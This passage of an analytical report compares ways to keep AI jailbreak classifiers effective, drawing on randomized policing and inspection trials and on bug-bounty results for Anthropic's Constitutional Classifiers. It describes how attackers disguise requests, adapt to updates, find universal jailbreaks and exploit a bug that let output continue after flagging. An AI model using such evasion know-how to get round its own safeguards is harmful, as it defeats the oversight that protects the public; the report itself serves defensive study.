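| Requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The classifier forgot very little, probably because each version started from the base model and trained on examples kept from every earlier round. Its scores on six general safety tests stayed about the same. The updates also worked beyond the company's own traffic, with the final version scoring between 92 and 97 on three published attacks that used the same techniques.

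But updates for one kind of threat did little to protect against the next. The score for requests disguised as mathematics had risen only from 58.0 to 68.7 after five updates aimed at other threats. A company that updates this way should still expect new kinds of attacks to get through at first.

Updating can also reduce false alarms. The original classifier wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests, and the updated one flagged under 2%. Each set of training examples included harmless requests that resembled the dangerous ones, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by blocking everything in an unfamiliar style.

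Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work but not the time before anyone noticed the threat. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in those months. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little available training data, because the models that generated the examples were weak in that language. It also handled only single requests or exchanges, not attacks spread over a long conversation.

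### Missed attacks and false alarms in other systems

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for unusual prompts and trains on them. Its performance on earlier material varied by only about 0.4% as it learned. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on the misinformation about territory, it scored just 18.8. The requests looked like ordinary text, so the classifier didn't flag them as unusual or train on them. In Sangfor's process, customers and staff confirmed such gaps.

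Adding examples to a safeguard is quicker than retraining it but can make it less precise. The filter in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compares each request with a stored reference set, to which its operator can add newly observed evasions. Adding them raised the share of harmless requests it wrongly flagged from 2.2% to 5.4%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that adds the jailbreaks it misses to a store of known attacks. After 90 adversarial prompts, its average detection rate reached 80%.

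Few of these tests involve attackers who adapt to an update. *EvoDefense* (2026) includes an adaptive attack, which succeeded 9.2% of the time against one small model. In a separate test, training the paper's classifier on one more kind of attack lowered attack success on three models. Neither result shows how long an attacker would need to get past the updated version.

### Choosing between the two

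Randomization can work before the company has seen any attack. It needs classifiers that are about equally good but have different weaknesses, and failed attempts must carry some penalty for the attacker. Updating needs only one classifier and works even when attackers can retry without penalty, as long as the company notices successful attacks and each repair stops many related ones. Peng and colleagues consider updating a poor sole defence when one dangerous answer could do great damage.

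Randomization and quick updates could help each other. If randomization makes a jailbreak fail half the time, attackers will leave more failed attempts in the company's records, and staff may notice the technique sooner. This would work best against attackers who use a jailbreak many times, and less well against someone who needs only one answer and gets it on the first try.

The most important measurement missing from the experiments on updating is how quickly attackers recover after an update. Nasr and colleagues tested fixed detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the automated searches that succeeded needed a median of 46 queries or fewer. Those attacks were prompt injections, and a newly updated jailbreak classifier might take longer to break. But if an attacker can make 46 queries in an hour, a classifier updated every 16 hours could still be vulnerable for most of the day.

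## Field trials of unpredictable inspection and policing

In most experiments on AI safeguards, the attackers are researchers or programs. Economists have studied how drunk drivers, market traders and local governments adapt to real enforcement. In some of these studies, police or inspectors were persuaded to follow schedules that the economists drew up.

Ordinary records don't reliably show whether unpredictable enforcement works better. Police tend to go where there is most trouble, and a department that varies its patrols may also be better run than one that doesn't. If researchers choose at random which areas get a fixed schedule and which get a changing one, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the schedules. Random assignment doesn't require a random schedule. An inspector who visits every Tuesday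 can be part of a randomized trial, as long as a lottery decided which markets got the Tuesday visits.

### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Before 2010, police in the Indian state of Rajasthan hardly ever checked drivers for alcohol. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, report on a campaign that the state police ran at 40 stations in 2010 and 183 more in 2011. Each station's chief first ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then assigned the stations at random:

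- At 75 stations, police were to hold every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, on the same day of the week.
- At 72 stations, the checkpoint moved among all three places on random days.
- The other 76 stations had no campaign.

In the 2011 round, the researchers also randomly assigned stations one, two or three checkpoints a week. Stations that rotated checkpoints among three roads had no more checkpoints than those that didn't, so each of their roads got about a third as many. The campaigns lasted one to three months.

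Nobody announced the checkpoints, so drivers learned about them mainly by encountering one. Police stopped about 13% of passing vehicles. When they caught a drunk driver, they impounded the vehicle, and the driver usually had to pay a fine of 2,000 rupees (about $50). Courts could also send drunk drivers to jail, but the researchers never saw this happen.

| Change compared with stations that had no campaign | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
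|---|---|---|
| Night accidents | −8% (could be chance) | −35% |
| Night deaths | −22% (could be chance) | −36% (borderline) |

These figures cover the campaign and the 90 days after it. They include accidents on every road in a station's area, so they would pick up crashes by drunk drivers who had switched roads to avoid the police. Rotation clearly did better at preventing accidents. For deaths, which were rarer, the difference between the two schedules could easily be chance. (The paper's abstract credits rotating checkpoints with reductions of 17% and 25%, but the body of the paper gives those as averages over both schedules.)

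The number of drunk drivers caught shows how people adapted. At fixed checkpoints, police caught about 0.1 fewer per night with each passing week, compared with an overall average of 1.26. At rotating checkpoints, the number hardly changed. Accidents in the area had not clearly fallen, so the smaller catch at fixed checkpoints was not enough to show that they were deterring people. Similarly, if an AI company's classifier blocks fewer requests each week, attackers may have given up or may have found a way around it.

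It is less certain where the drivers went. After the campaign, police were supposed to hold one more checkpoint at the second-ranked place in each area, but only 109 stations did. If drivers at the fixed stations had moved to the next road, police should have caught more there than at stations with no campaign. They caught 32% fewer, though that difference could be chance, and at the rotating stations they caught 63% fewer.

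Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model of how drivers learn, which they fitted to data on arrests and accidents. In the model, drivers who met a checkpoint on the first road suspected that the second was risky too. They thought the third road was much safer, so they tried it and found no police. This rerouting is inferred from the model, because the police had no checkpoints on the third road in those areas.

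Drivers seem to have learned about the checkpoints mostly from their own experience. The number of drunk drivers caught did not drop sharply in the few days after a checkpoint, as it should have if news had spread quickly. The campaign also had no detectable effect in the areas of neighbouring stations. Drivers were also slow to notice that the campaign had ended. At the rotating stations, night accidents stayed almost as low in the 90 days after the campaign as during it.

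The researchers then used the model to look for the best way to spend 20 checkpoints in 120 days:

| What drivers believe at the start | Best length of campaign | Share of checkpoints on the top-ranked road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drivers in Rajasthan believed | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| The same, but police announce the start | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Accurate beliefs from long experience | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

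These are simulations, and the researchers had no separate campaign to test them on. But they fit the theorem on mixed commitment, under which a leader loses nothing by openly committing to the right probabilities. Drivers who know the policy stay off the road as soon as they see a campaign has begun. The plan in the last row still needs the 10% of checkpoints on the other two roads, because experienced drivers would otherwise know those roads were safe.

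The rotating stations changed both the day and the place, but they also covered three roads instead of one, so the trial can't isolate the effect of unpredictability. It doesn't show how much worse a rotation over the same roads would have done if police had published it in advance.

### Illegal fish in Chilean markets

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September while it breeds. Fish vendors move between street markets on a fixed weekly schedule. The same group might sell in one neighbourhood on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays.

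For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran a trial with the national fish service during the 2015 ban. They randomly assigned 39 groups of vendors to inspections on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekdays at the same hour, and 44 groups to inspections on days that varied from week to week. Another 23 groups had no planned inspections. Separately, they randomized whether inspectors came once or twice a week. The inspectors didn't know they were part of a study.

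A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Vendors saw each inspection of their own market but had to guess when the next one would come. Suppose a vendor works four days a week, earns $25 a day and expects one inspection a week. If the inspection could come on any working day, selling hake openly carries an expected fine of $50 a day, twice what the vendor earns. If it always comes on Tuesday, the vendor can sell hake on the other three days at no risk.

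To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent 29 trained shoppers to ask for hake at the stalls. The shoppers didn't know which markets had inspections. Vendors who had no hake on display sometimes took it out of a cooler behind the price board. Others kept it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. The ban also covered frozen hake, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for selling it. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh.

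| Inspections | What counts as selling hake | Extra fall in stalls selling it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All schedules, no publicity campaign | Fresh fish on display | 17.8 |
| All schedules, no publicity campaign | Any hake, including hidden or "frozen" | 13.0 (could be chance) |
| Predictable | Any hake | 6.0 (could be chance) |
| Unpredictable | Any hake | 19.2 |
| Once a week | Any hake | 16.2 (borderline) |
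| Twice a week | Any hake | 7.0 (could be chance) |

Sales also fell where there were no planned inspections, so the table shows only the additional fall. (The last four rows include groups whose customers also received letters, flyers and posters about the ban.)

The first two rows show that the result depends on what the researchers counted. If they had counted only the fish on display, as a passing official might, they would have reported a clear success. When hidden and "frozen" fish also count as sales, the estimated effect shrinks by more than a quarter and is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The test of the password filter described earlier had the same weakness as counting only the fish on display.

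Unpredictable inspections did better even when the shoppers counted concealed fish. A gap as large as the one between 19.2 and 6.0 would arise less than 4% of the time if predictability made no difference. But the size of the benefit from unpredictable inspections is uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from about 1 to 38 points.

Vendors adapted within the month. Few hid or "froze" hake in the first week, but by the last week nearly 70% of the stalls still selling it in the inspected groups did one or the other, and after a fourth inspection almost all of them did. Information also seems to have spread between markets. Among vendors without planned inspections, about 4% hid or "froze" hake if an inspected group worked within 10 kilometres, and none did if the nearest inspected group was further away.

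Vendors also shifted their sales to markets and weekdays on which they had not seen an inspector. This shift is expected under a predictable schedule, but the evidence is weaker than for the main comparison because the fish service chose which of a group's markets to visit, rather than drawing them by lottery. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also did not specify their tests of learning before the trial.

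They argue that inspecting twice a week backfired because vendors who were inspected more often learned sooner what inspectors overlooked. This is plausible, and sales in the two groups did diverge towards the end of the month. But the difference between 16.2 and 7.0 could easily be due to chance, so it would be a mistake to cut inspections because of this trial alone.

Unpredictable inspections cost about 10% more to run because inspectors had to be available on more days. The researchers estimated that these inspections still cost less per hake saved, at $4.51 compared with $13.11 for predictable ones. The publicity campaign cost $4.98 per hake saved, and no vendor in the areas that had only the campaign hid or "froze" hake. According to *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, the government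 later expanded the publicity and the fish service made its inspections less predictable.

### Air monitors with a published calendar

In both trials, people had to work out the schedule from what they saw. Under the US Clean Air Act, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency publishes a calendar of monitoring days for the coming year. To save money, many of the stations that measure soot and other fine particles run only on those days, which are one in every six.

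*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 such stations on days they ran and days they did not. The study is observational because nobody assigned the schedules at random. But few other causes of pollution follow a six-day cycle, which falls on each day of the week in turn.

The satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap around stations that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where stations that ran one day in six closed. After those closures, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others, so people seem to have been cutting pollution because it was being measured.

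The gap was much larger than average when a county risked breaking the federal limits, which brings stricter rules for its factories and can cost it federal money for roads. The gap was over 7% when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was none when the air had recently been clean. If ground readings moved in proportion and the gap persisted, a county with a true average of 16 would record just under 15 and appear to comply.

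The gap depended on pollution in the previous month but not in earlier ones, so someone was following the readings and reacting within weeks. Local governments probably helped. On days when the monitor was running, they were about 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to drive less and save energy. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products factories, which often have spare capacity and can move production to another day more easily than a power station can.

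Zou shows the harm from a fully visible schedule but not how much of it a random schedule would prevent. A random schedule might not stay secret, because the staff who collect and analyse the filters need some notice, and local governments could pass the calendar on to polluters. Running the monitors more often may be simpler. At stations that ran one day in three, the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3%, which could be chance. However, the agency tends to use more frequent schedules where the air is dirtier, so these stations may not be comparable with the others. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 per station per year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six.

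An unpredictable inspection schedule doesn't help if the people being inspected control the monitor and can switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for strategic shutdowns at more than 1,300 US monitors and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

### From roads and markets to software

Unpredictable checks deterred people in Rajasthan and Chile because the penalties for being caught were high. If the fine for selling hake were $20 instead of $200, the vendor in the earlier example would expect to lose $5 a day and would probably keep selling. Jailbreakers who use throwaway accounts lose even less when they are caught.

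The police and the fish service also controlled how quickly people could learn. A vendor who needed four inspections to find the loopholes had to wait two to four weeks, and the fish service could have lengthened the wait by sending inspectors less often. A program attacking a chatbot, by contrast, can make dozens of attempts in minutes.

People who attack software can also copy what works, as those who trade jailbreaks online do. Drunk drivers in Rajasthan showed little sign of warning one another, and a driver who heard of a road without a checkpoint still had to take a detour to use it. We can therefore infer little from the results about how long a randomized classifier would remain effective against anonymous users.

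The trials are more relevant to human review of business customers' traffic, because a company can read only a small share of it and a customer caught misusing the model could lose a service it depends on. Even so, both trials measured average behaviour among many offenders. A 35% fall in night accidents is a great success for a police force, but a company trying to prevent a single catastrophic misuse needs to know about the most determined offenders, and neither trial followed them separately.

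## Security patrols scheduled with game theory

The police in Rajasthan gave each of three roads about the same share of their rotating checkpoints. Several US security agencies have instead used software that works out how often to guard each place, given how much damage an attack there would do and how attackers would respond. A group at the University of Southern California led by Milind Tambe built the first of these systems, ARMOR, for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. The police began using it in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints, and that November to schedule patrols by bomb-sniffing dogs. The group also built IRIS for the US air marshals and PROTECT for the Coast Guard.

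The airport has eight terminals and five inbound roads where police can set up checkpoints. Before ARMOR, the police set up one checkpoint each day and left it in place all day. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) found that the old schedules moved through the roads in a rough cycle and never used the same one two days running. An attacker who saw a checkpoint on Monday could therefore expect that road to be clear on Tuesday. James Butts, who oversaw law enforcement at the city's airports, said in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* that terrorists can spend 18 to 36 months watching a target.

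### How ARMOR makes a schedule

*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes how the police turn estimates of risk into a schedule.

Police and other experts first estimate, for each road, how likely a checkpoint is to catch an attacker and how much damage an attacker could do by getting through. Heavy traffic makes catching an attacker less likely. The experts make these estimates for several types of attacker, such as a well-financed terrorist group and an amateur, and estimate how likely each type is. ARMOR stores payoffs for many combinations of conditions, so officers don't have to re-enter them for each schedule.

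A program called a solver then finds the probabilities that serve the police best, assuming that each type of attacker knows these probabilities and either picks its own best target or stays away. In the largest game for the dog patrols, the police had 784 possible assignments. The solver took about 80 seconds with four types of attacker, while an older method couldn't finish within 20 minutes with more than two.

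Next, ARMOR draws a schedule at random. Suppose the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and an attack by road C would do much less damage than one by A or B. The solver might assign a 70% chance to guarding A and B, 15% to A and C, and 15% to B and C. A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C would have one 30% of the time.

Officers can override the result by requiring or forbidding a checkpoint at a certain time and place. In the example, forbidding a checkpoint on C leaves only one possible schedule, so an attacker who learned of the ban would know exactly where the police were. ARMOR warns officers when they force an unlikely combination or block a likely one, but leaves the decision to them. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that officers rarely used this power, though having it helped them trust the system.

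### Air marshals and ferries

The air marshals began a trial of IRIS in October 2009. Their scheduling problem is much larger, because they have tens of thousands of flights a day to consider and each marshal's series of flights must end in their home city. With only 20 marshals and 1,000 flights, there are about 10^41 possible combinations.

Estimating payoffs was also harder. In one test with 2,571 flights, staff would have had to enter 10,284 values, four for each flight. With IRIS, they instead rated general attributes of flights, which took 114 entries, and the software calculated the payoffs from those ratings. However, one misjudged attribute can distort the payoffs for many flights.

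The U.S. Coast Guard started using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011. The agency oversees security at 361 ports, according to its *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012), and was by then also testing the system in New York. Later versions scheduled patrol boats to escort ferries, which are moving targets. PROTECT also allows for attackers who make mistakes, whereas ARMOR assumes that they always choose the best target.

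### Judging a defence when attacks are rare

A security agency wants fewer attacks, less damage and lower costs. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) compares ways to test whether a system like ARMOR achieves this. Switching the system on and off to compare the number of attacks would be impractical and perhaps unethical. The agency also can't count the attacks that people planned and then abandoned, though deterring them may be the system's main benefit.

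A lack of attacks is weak evidence that ARMOR works. In January 2008 Route Fifty reported that there had been no terrorist incidents at the airport since ARMOR began, but warned that it was hard to credit the software for this. Suppose the airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average without ARMOR. The chance of five months without an attack would be about 98%, or about 99% if ARMOR halved the risk. Even ten years without an attack would be weak evidence, since the chance would be about 61% without ARMOR and 78% with it.

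Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend combining several kinds of indirect evidence. Much of the evidence for ARMOR comes from calculations with its own model. Across four games based on the dog patrols, three teams scheduled by ARMOR earned the police an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams placed uniformly at random earned −1.47. That is a large advantage, but ARMOR's schedules were scored with the same payoffs used to create them. If the experts had underrated a terminal, this comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake.

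Some other tests address that weakness. When the researchers quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the checkpoint schedules hardly changed. They also paid volunteers to play attackers in a game about stealing treasure from pirates. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones whether the volunteers could see the pirates' strategy fully, partly or not at all. This is useful evidence of how people respond to a mixed strategy, though the volunteers were not terrorists and had far less than 18 months to prepare.

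Researchers can also measure predictability directly. Jain and colleagues simulated attackers who looked for patterns in up to 100 days of checkpoints, and the police did better with ARMOR than with schedules like the old ones. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *AI for Social Impact* that the Coast Guard's own evaluation also found that PROTECT made its patrols less predictable. But an unpredictable schedule can still be a bad one, since tossing a coin to choose between a crowded terminal and an empty car park would waste half the patrols.

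Security experts praised ARMOR. Butts said it made travellers safer, and a team of Israeli transport specialists called it a key part of the airport's defences. Such experts would probably notice an obvious flaw, but they can't say how much risk the system removes. A mock attack by trained staff would be a more realistic test, but it would be dangerous unless the guards knew about it, which would make it less realistic. The result of a single exercise also might not be typical.

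*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes an exercise in which Los Angeles transit agencies had 80 officers patrol ten stations while observers judged the patrols and nobody attacked. Officers followed schedules made by people in the first half and by software in the second. Observers rated the second half higher on 11 of 12 statements about security. However, the officers had had several hours of practice by then, and observers rated how secure the stations seemed, which may not match how hard they were to attack.

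### Guns and drugs at the airport

The police had more concrete results from the checkpoints. Butts reported that in the first five months they found three firearms, three cars carrying drugs and one car carrying people of interest to the intelligence services. In January 2009, police found guns at seven stops, including 22 in one car. Jain and colleagues counted 30 drug offences at checkpoints in 2008, compared with four in the 15 months before ARMOR.

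The software may not have caused this rise, because other things changed too. The airport's security budget had grown, so the police could run several checkpoints at once instead of one. ARMOR also helped choose which cars to search, and airport employees, who weren't used to searches, were now more likely to face one. More checkpoints or a different choice of cars could have raised the number of seizures even if the checkpoint locations made no difference. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing too many conclusions from the figures.

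The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in port after it adopted PROTECT, without adding boats or crews. Extra resources, one of the alternative explanations for the airport's figures, therefore can't explain this increase. The increase still doesn't show deterrence, because a patrol that scared smugglers away would eventually find fewer of them.

### The transit patrol trial

Fare dodging is easier to study than terrorism because it is far more common. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, by Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, reports the closest thing to a controlled comparison of these systems. The comparison ran for 21 weekdays in July and August 2013 on the Blue Line, a Los Angeles rail line with 22 stations.

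Each day a team of two officers checked fares for up to two hours. On some days their schedule came from a security game, and on others it was random, with every available action equally likely. The officers didn't know which kind of schedule they had. A capture means a warning, a citation or an arrest.

| | Game-theoretic schedule | Uniform random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 11 | 10 |
| Minutes of patrol | 855 | 765 |
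| Passengers checked per 30 minutes | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Captures per 30 minutes | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The game-theoretic schedule led to 63% more captures, a difference too large to put down to chance. But the last row shows that the officers were no better at picking out fare dodgers. They caught more because the schedule sent them to busier trains and stations, where they checked more people.

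The trial is therefore good evidence for giving important places more weight, but provides very little evidence about unpredictability. Both schedules were random, and 21 days of short patrols gave riders too little time to learn either one. A schedule that kept officers at the busiest stations might have done as well at first. Delle Fave and colleagues didn't have time to test that, but they expect riders would eventually have learned to avoid those stations.

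Officers could also change a schedule they thought was unproductive, and they did so on eight of the ten days with the uniform schedule but never with the game-theoretic one. If their judgement was good, the game-theoretic schedule was compared with something better than a purely random schedule.

An earlier version of the software had failed because it gave officers a fixed list of trains and stations, and they fell behind whenever they had to write a citation or help a passenger. In a simulation of another line, a 5% chance of delay raised fare evasion from 11% to 74% if officers abandoned the list after the first interruption. The version in the trial could issue new instructions starting from the officers' current location, and officers requested them 34 times because of delays. A company that schedules human reviewers would need a similar way to update their schedules, since an urgent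 case can easily take up a reviewer's afternoon.

### Where the savings come from

One claim about these systems is that they have saved more than $100 million. The figure may come from benefit-cost studies by CREATE, a research centre at USC, but it doesn't match them closely. In *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) give these estimates:

| System | Cost | Median net benefit |
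|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |

The three benefits add up to about $594 million, and nearly nine-tenths of that is from IRIS, the air marshal system. Without IRIS, the total is about $64 million, so whether the systems passed $100 million depends on its benefit.

Most of ARMOR's calculated benefit is saved wages. In *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, Maya (2019) assumes that ARMOR let the airport use two patrol teams instead of four for ten years, saving about $3.03 million a year. Extra seizures of drugs and guns add only $145,000, and the calculation leaves out the value of preventing an attack.

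The estimated saving depends heavily on the assumption that staff was halved. That assumption resembles the finding that three dog teams did better than six, but that finding came from a model. Taylor and colleagues report that the airport was running more checkpoints than before, so the saving may be the extra money it would have needed for equal protection rather than a cut in its spending. CREATE had also helped fund ARMOR, the project it was assessing.

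The benefits of PROTECT and IRIS depend more on estimates of how much they improved security. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, studied the airport patrols and the air marshals and found large net benefits for both. They argue that if agencies make rational decisions, we can value a relative improvement in security without knowing the absolute level of risk, but they acknowledge large uncertainties about how much risk the systems removed. The $530 million for IRIS is therefore best read as a model estimate, since nobody has observed savings on that scale.

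### Learning how poachers behave

Wildlife rangers have even fewer patrols to spare. At one point, 60 rangers covered Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, about 65 square kilometres each. But they have much more data than an airport, because they remove over a thousand snares a year and record where they found them.

Tambe's group used such records to build PAWS, a system that predicts where poachers will strike and plans patrols. Early versions used features such as the number of animals, the slope and past patrols to estimate how attractive each square kilometre was to poachers, because a poacher doesn't study the rangers' probabilities and calculate a best response. This worked only partly in Queen Elizabeth, another Ugandan park. Few squares there had any recorded poaching, and a square with no record might have been safe or might have contained snares the rangers had missed.

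Later versions of PAWS relied more on machine learning. One combined models trained for different amounts of patrolling, so that a lack of recorded poaching was treated as stronger evidence of its absence where rangers had searched thoroughly. In a first field test, rangers went to two rarely patrolled areas that PAWS had marked as dangerous and found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of earlier months. Over another eight months in 27 areas, they found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked where PAWS predicted a high threat as where it predicted a low threat.

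These tests show that PAWS can predict where snares are, but not that its patrols reduced poaching. Poachers who kept losing snares in one place might move to another, so a defender who learns from data needs to keep collecting it, including from places where the model predicts no snares.

### How long agencies kept them

Jain and colleagues thought continued use was perhaps the most conclusive evidence in favour of ARMOR and IRIS. It is some evidence, but an agency might keep a scheduling program just because it saves staff time.

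The airport police used ARMOR for about ten years, and the savings estimate covers 2008 to 2017. By 2016 a company run by Tambe's former students had taken it over, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016). The Coast Guard was using PROTECT in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston that year. Perrault and colleagues wrote in 2020 that IRIS was still in use, and Harvard course slides from 2022 list its start date as 2009 with no end date. These sources don't establish that PROTECT or IRIS is still running in 2026. PAWS was due to become part of SMART, a record-keeping program that more than 800 protected areas had adopted by 2020.

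### Which AI safeguards resemble patrols

Randomization suited the airport for four reasons, and AI safeguards share them to very different degrees.

| | Airport patrols | Human review of business customers | Audits of paid raters | Classifier open to anonymous users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a known list of targets? | Yes, roads and terminals | Partly: accounts are known, forms of misuse aren't | Mostly: raters and samples are known | No, attackers can always reword a request |
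| Are checks scarce? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it can check every request |
| Is surveillance slow or costly? | Yes | Often | Often | No |
| Does a failed attempt cost the attacker a lot? | Yes | Often, the customer may lose the service | Often, the rater may lose the work | Rarely |

As in the earlier audit example, deterrence depends on how much the attacker loses by failing. In an illustrative game from Jain and colleagues, an attacker gains 30 by hitting an unguarded target and loses 10 if the target is guarded. If the attacker gets 0 by not attacking, the defender has to guard the target more than 75% of the time to deter an attack. If the attacker lost 270 instead of 10, guarding it more than 10% of the time would be enough.

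ARMOR assumes that attackers know its probabilities, so the main danger from surveillance is a lookout who reports where a checkpoint is today. The police reduced this risk by moving checkpoints during the day. A company can hide its reviewers' choices more easily, as long as customers can't tell which of their requests a person has read.

Like the park rangers, AI companies have extensive records of the attempts they blocked and few of the jailbreaks they missed, so a model trained on those records could send reviewers back to the places they already watch.

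Because ARMOR's job was to protect one airport, Taylor and colleagues reasonably count it as a success if an attacker goes elsewhere. An AI company might feel the same about a user who gives up and switches to another company's model, but the public benefits only if that model is less capable or better protected.

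## Records of AI safeguards in public use

People try to get past AI safeguards every day, while an airport may go decades without an attack. A developer that hosts its own model can log those attempts, ban accounts and replace a classifier that fails, steps that most of the laboratory tests didn't allow. Some developers and outside testers have published what they found. Records for one family of Anthropic classifiers now cover nearly two years.

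### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but not advice on buying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote harmful and harmless examples to fit the rules, and the team trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples.

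The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a non-expert building a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell whether an answer was right, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be much less useful to that person.

They invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The top prize was $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent roughly 4,700 hours trying (possibly as few as 3,200), and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

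The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the team built a version that refused fewer and was cheaper to run. It raised refusals on Anthropic's public chatbot by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreaks it had not seen before, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, and the low refusal rate was measured on the later version, so the first paper doesn't show that a single system both withstood that testing and kept refusals low. That February, Anthropic put a demonstration version online for a week. Four people jailbroke it on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

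A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported on three successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The original classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, so an attacker could make each look harmless on its own. The first successor was a single classifier that read the answer together with the request. It needed more computation, so the team next added a small classifier that screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the last version, the screening is done by a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier.

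Bounty participants tried to get each system to answer eight dangerous questions. A "high-risk" jailbreak produced answers to at least six of them with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and a universal one produced answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (original = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
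| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system in the table adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, which is a large drop if the first system cost about as much as the one in the 2025 paper.

The evidence that security improved at each step is weaker. If the last system were only as strong as the one before it, the same number of attempts would have produced at most one high-risk jailbreak about 48% of the time. Even at the original system's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The test also changed between the second and third systems, when the team replaced four of the eight questions and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote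 that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with automated tools and a lot of effort, so a zero in the table means only that no one in the bounty succeeded.

In a month of scoring real traffic in the background, the last system would have refused one request in 2,000, including any that were dangerous. People who work in chemistry or biology would probably be refused more often. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

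Tests of the probe also add evidence on whether safeguards have different weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and that averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores blocked more jailbreaks than using either alone. But this comparison used stored jailbreaks from earlier testers, so it doesn't show how well the pair would resist someone attacking both at once.

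Attackers who got past the safeguards often received worse answers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32% when the researchers applied the disguise from one jailbreak and 49% when they applied the disguise from another. The gap between the two jailbreaks suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Some failures came from outside the classifiers. In the 2025 bounty, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a programming error that let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. An attacker could exploit such an error, and a test of the classifier alone would miss it.

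### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

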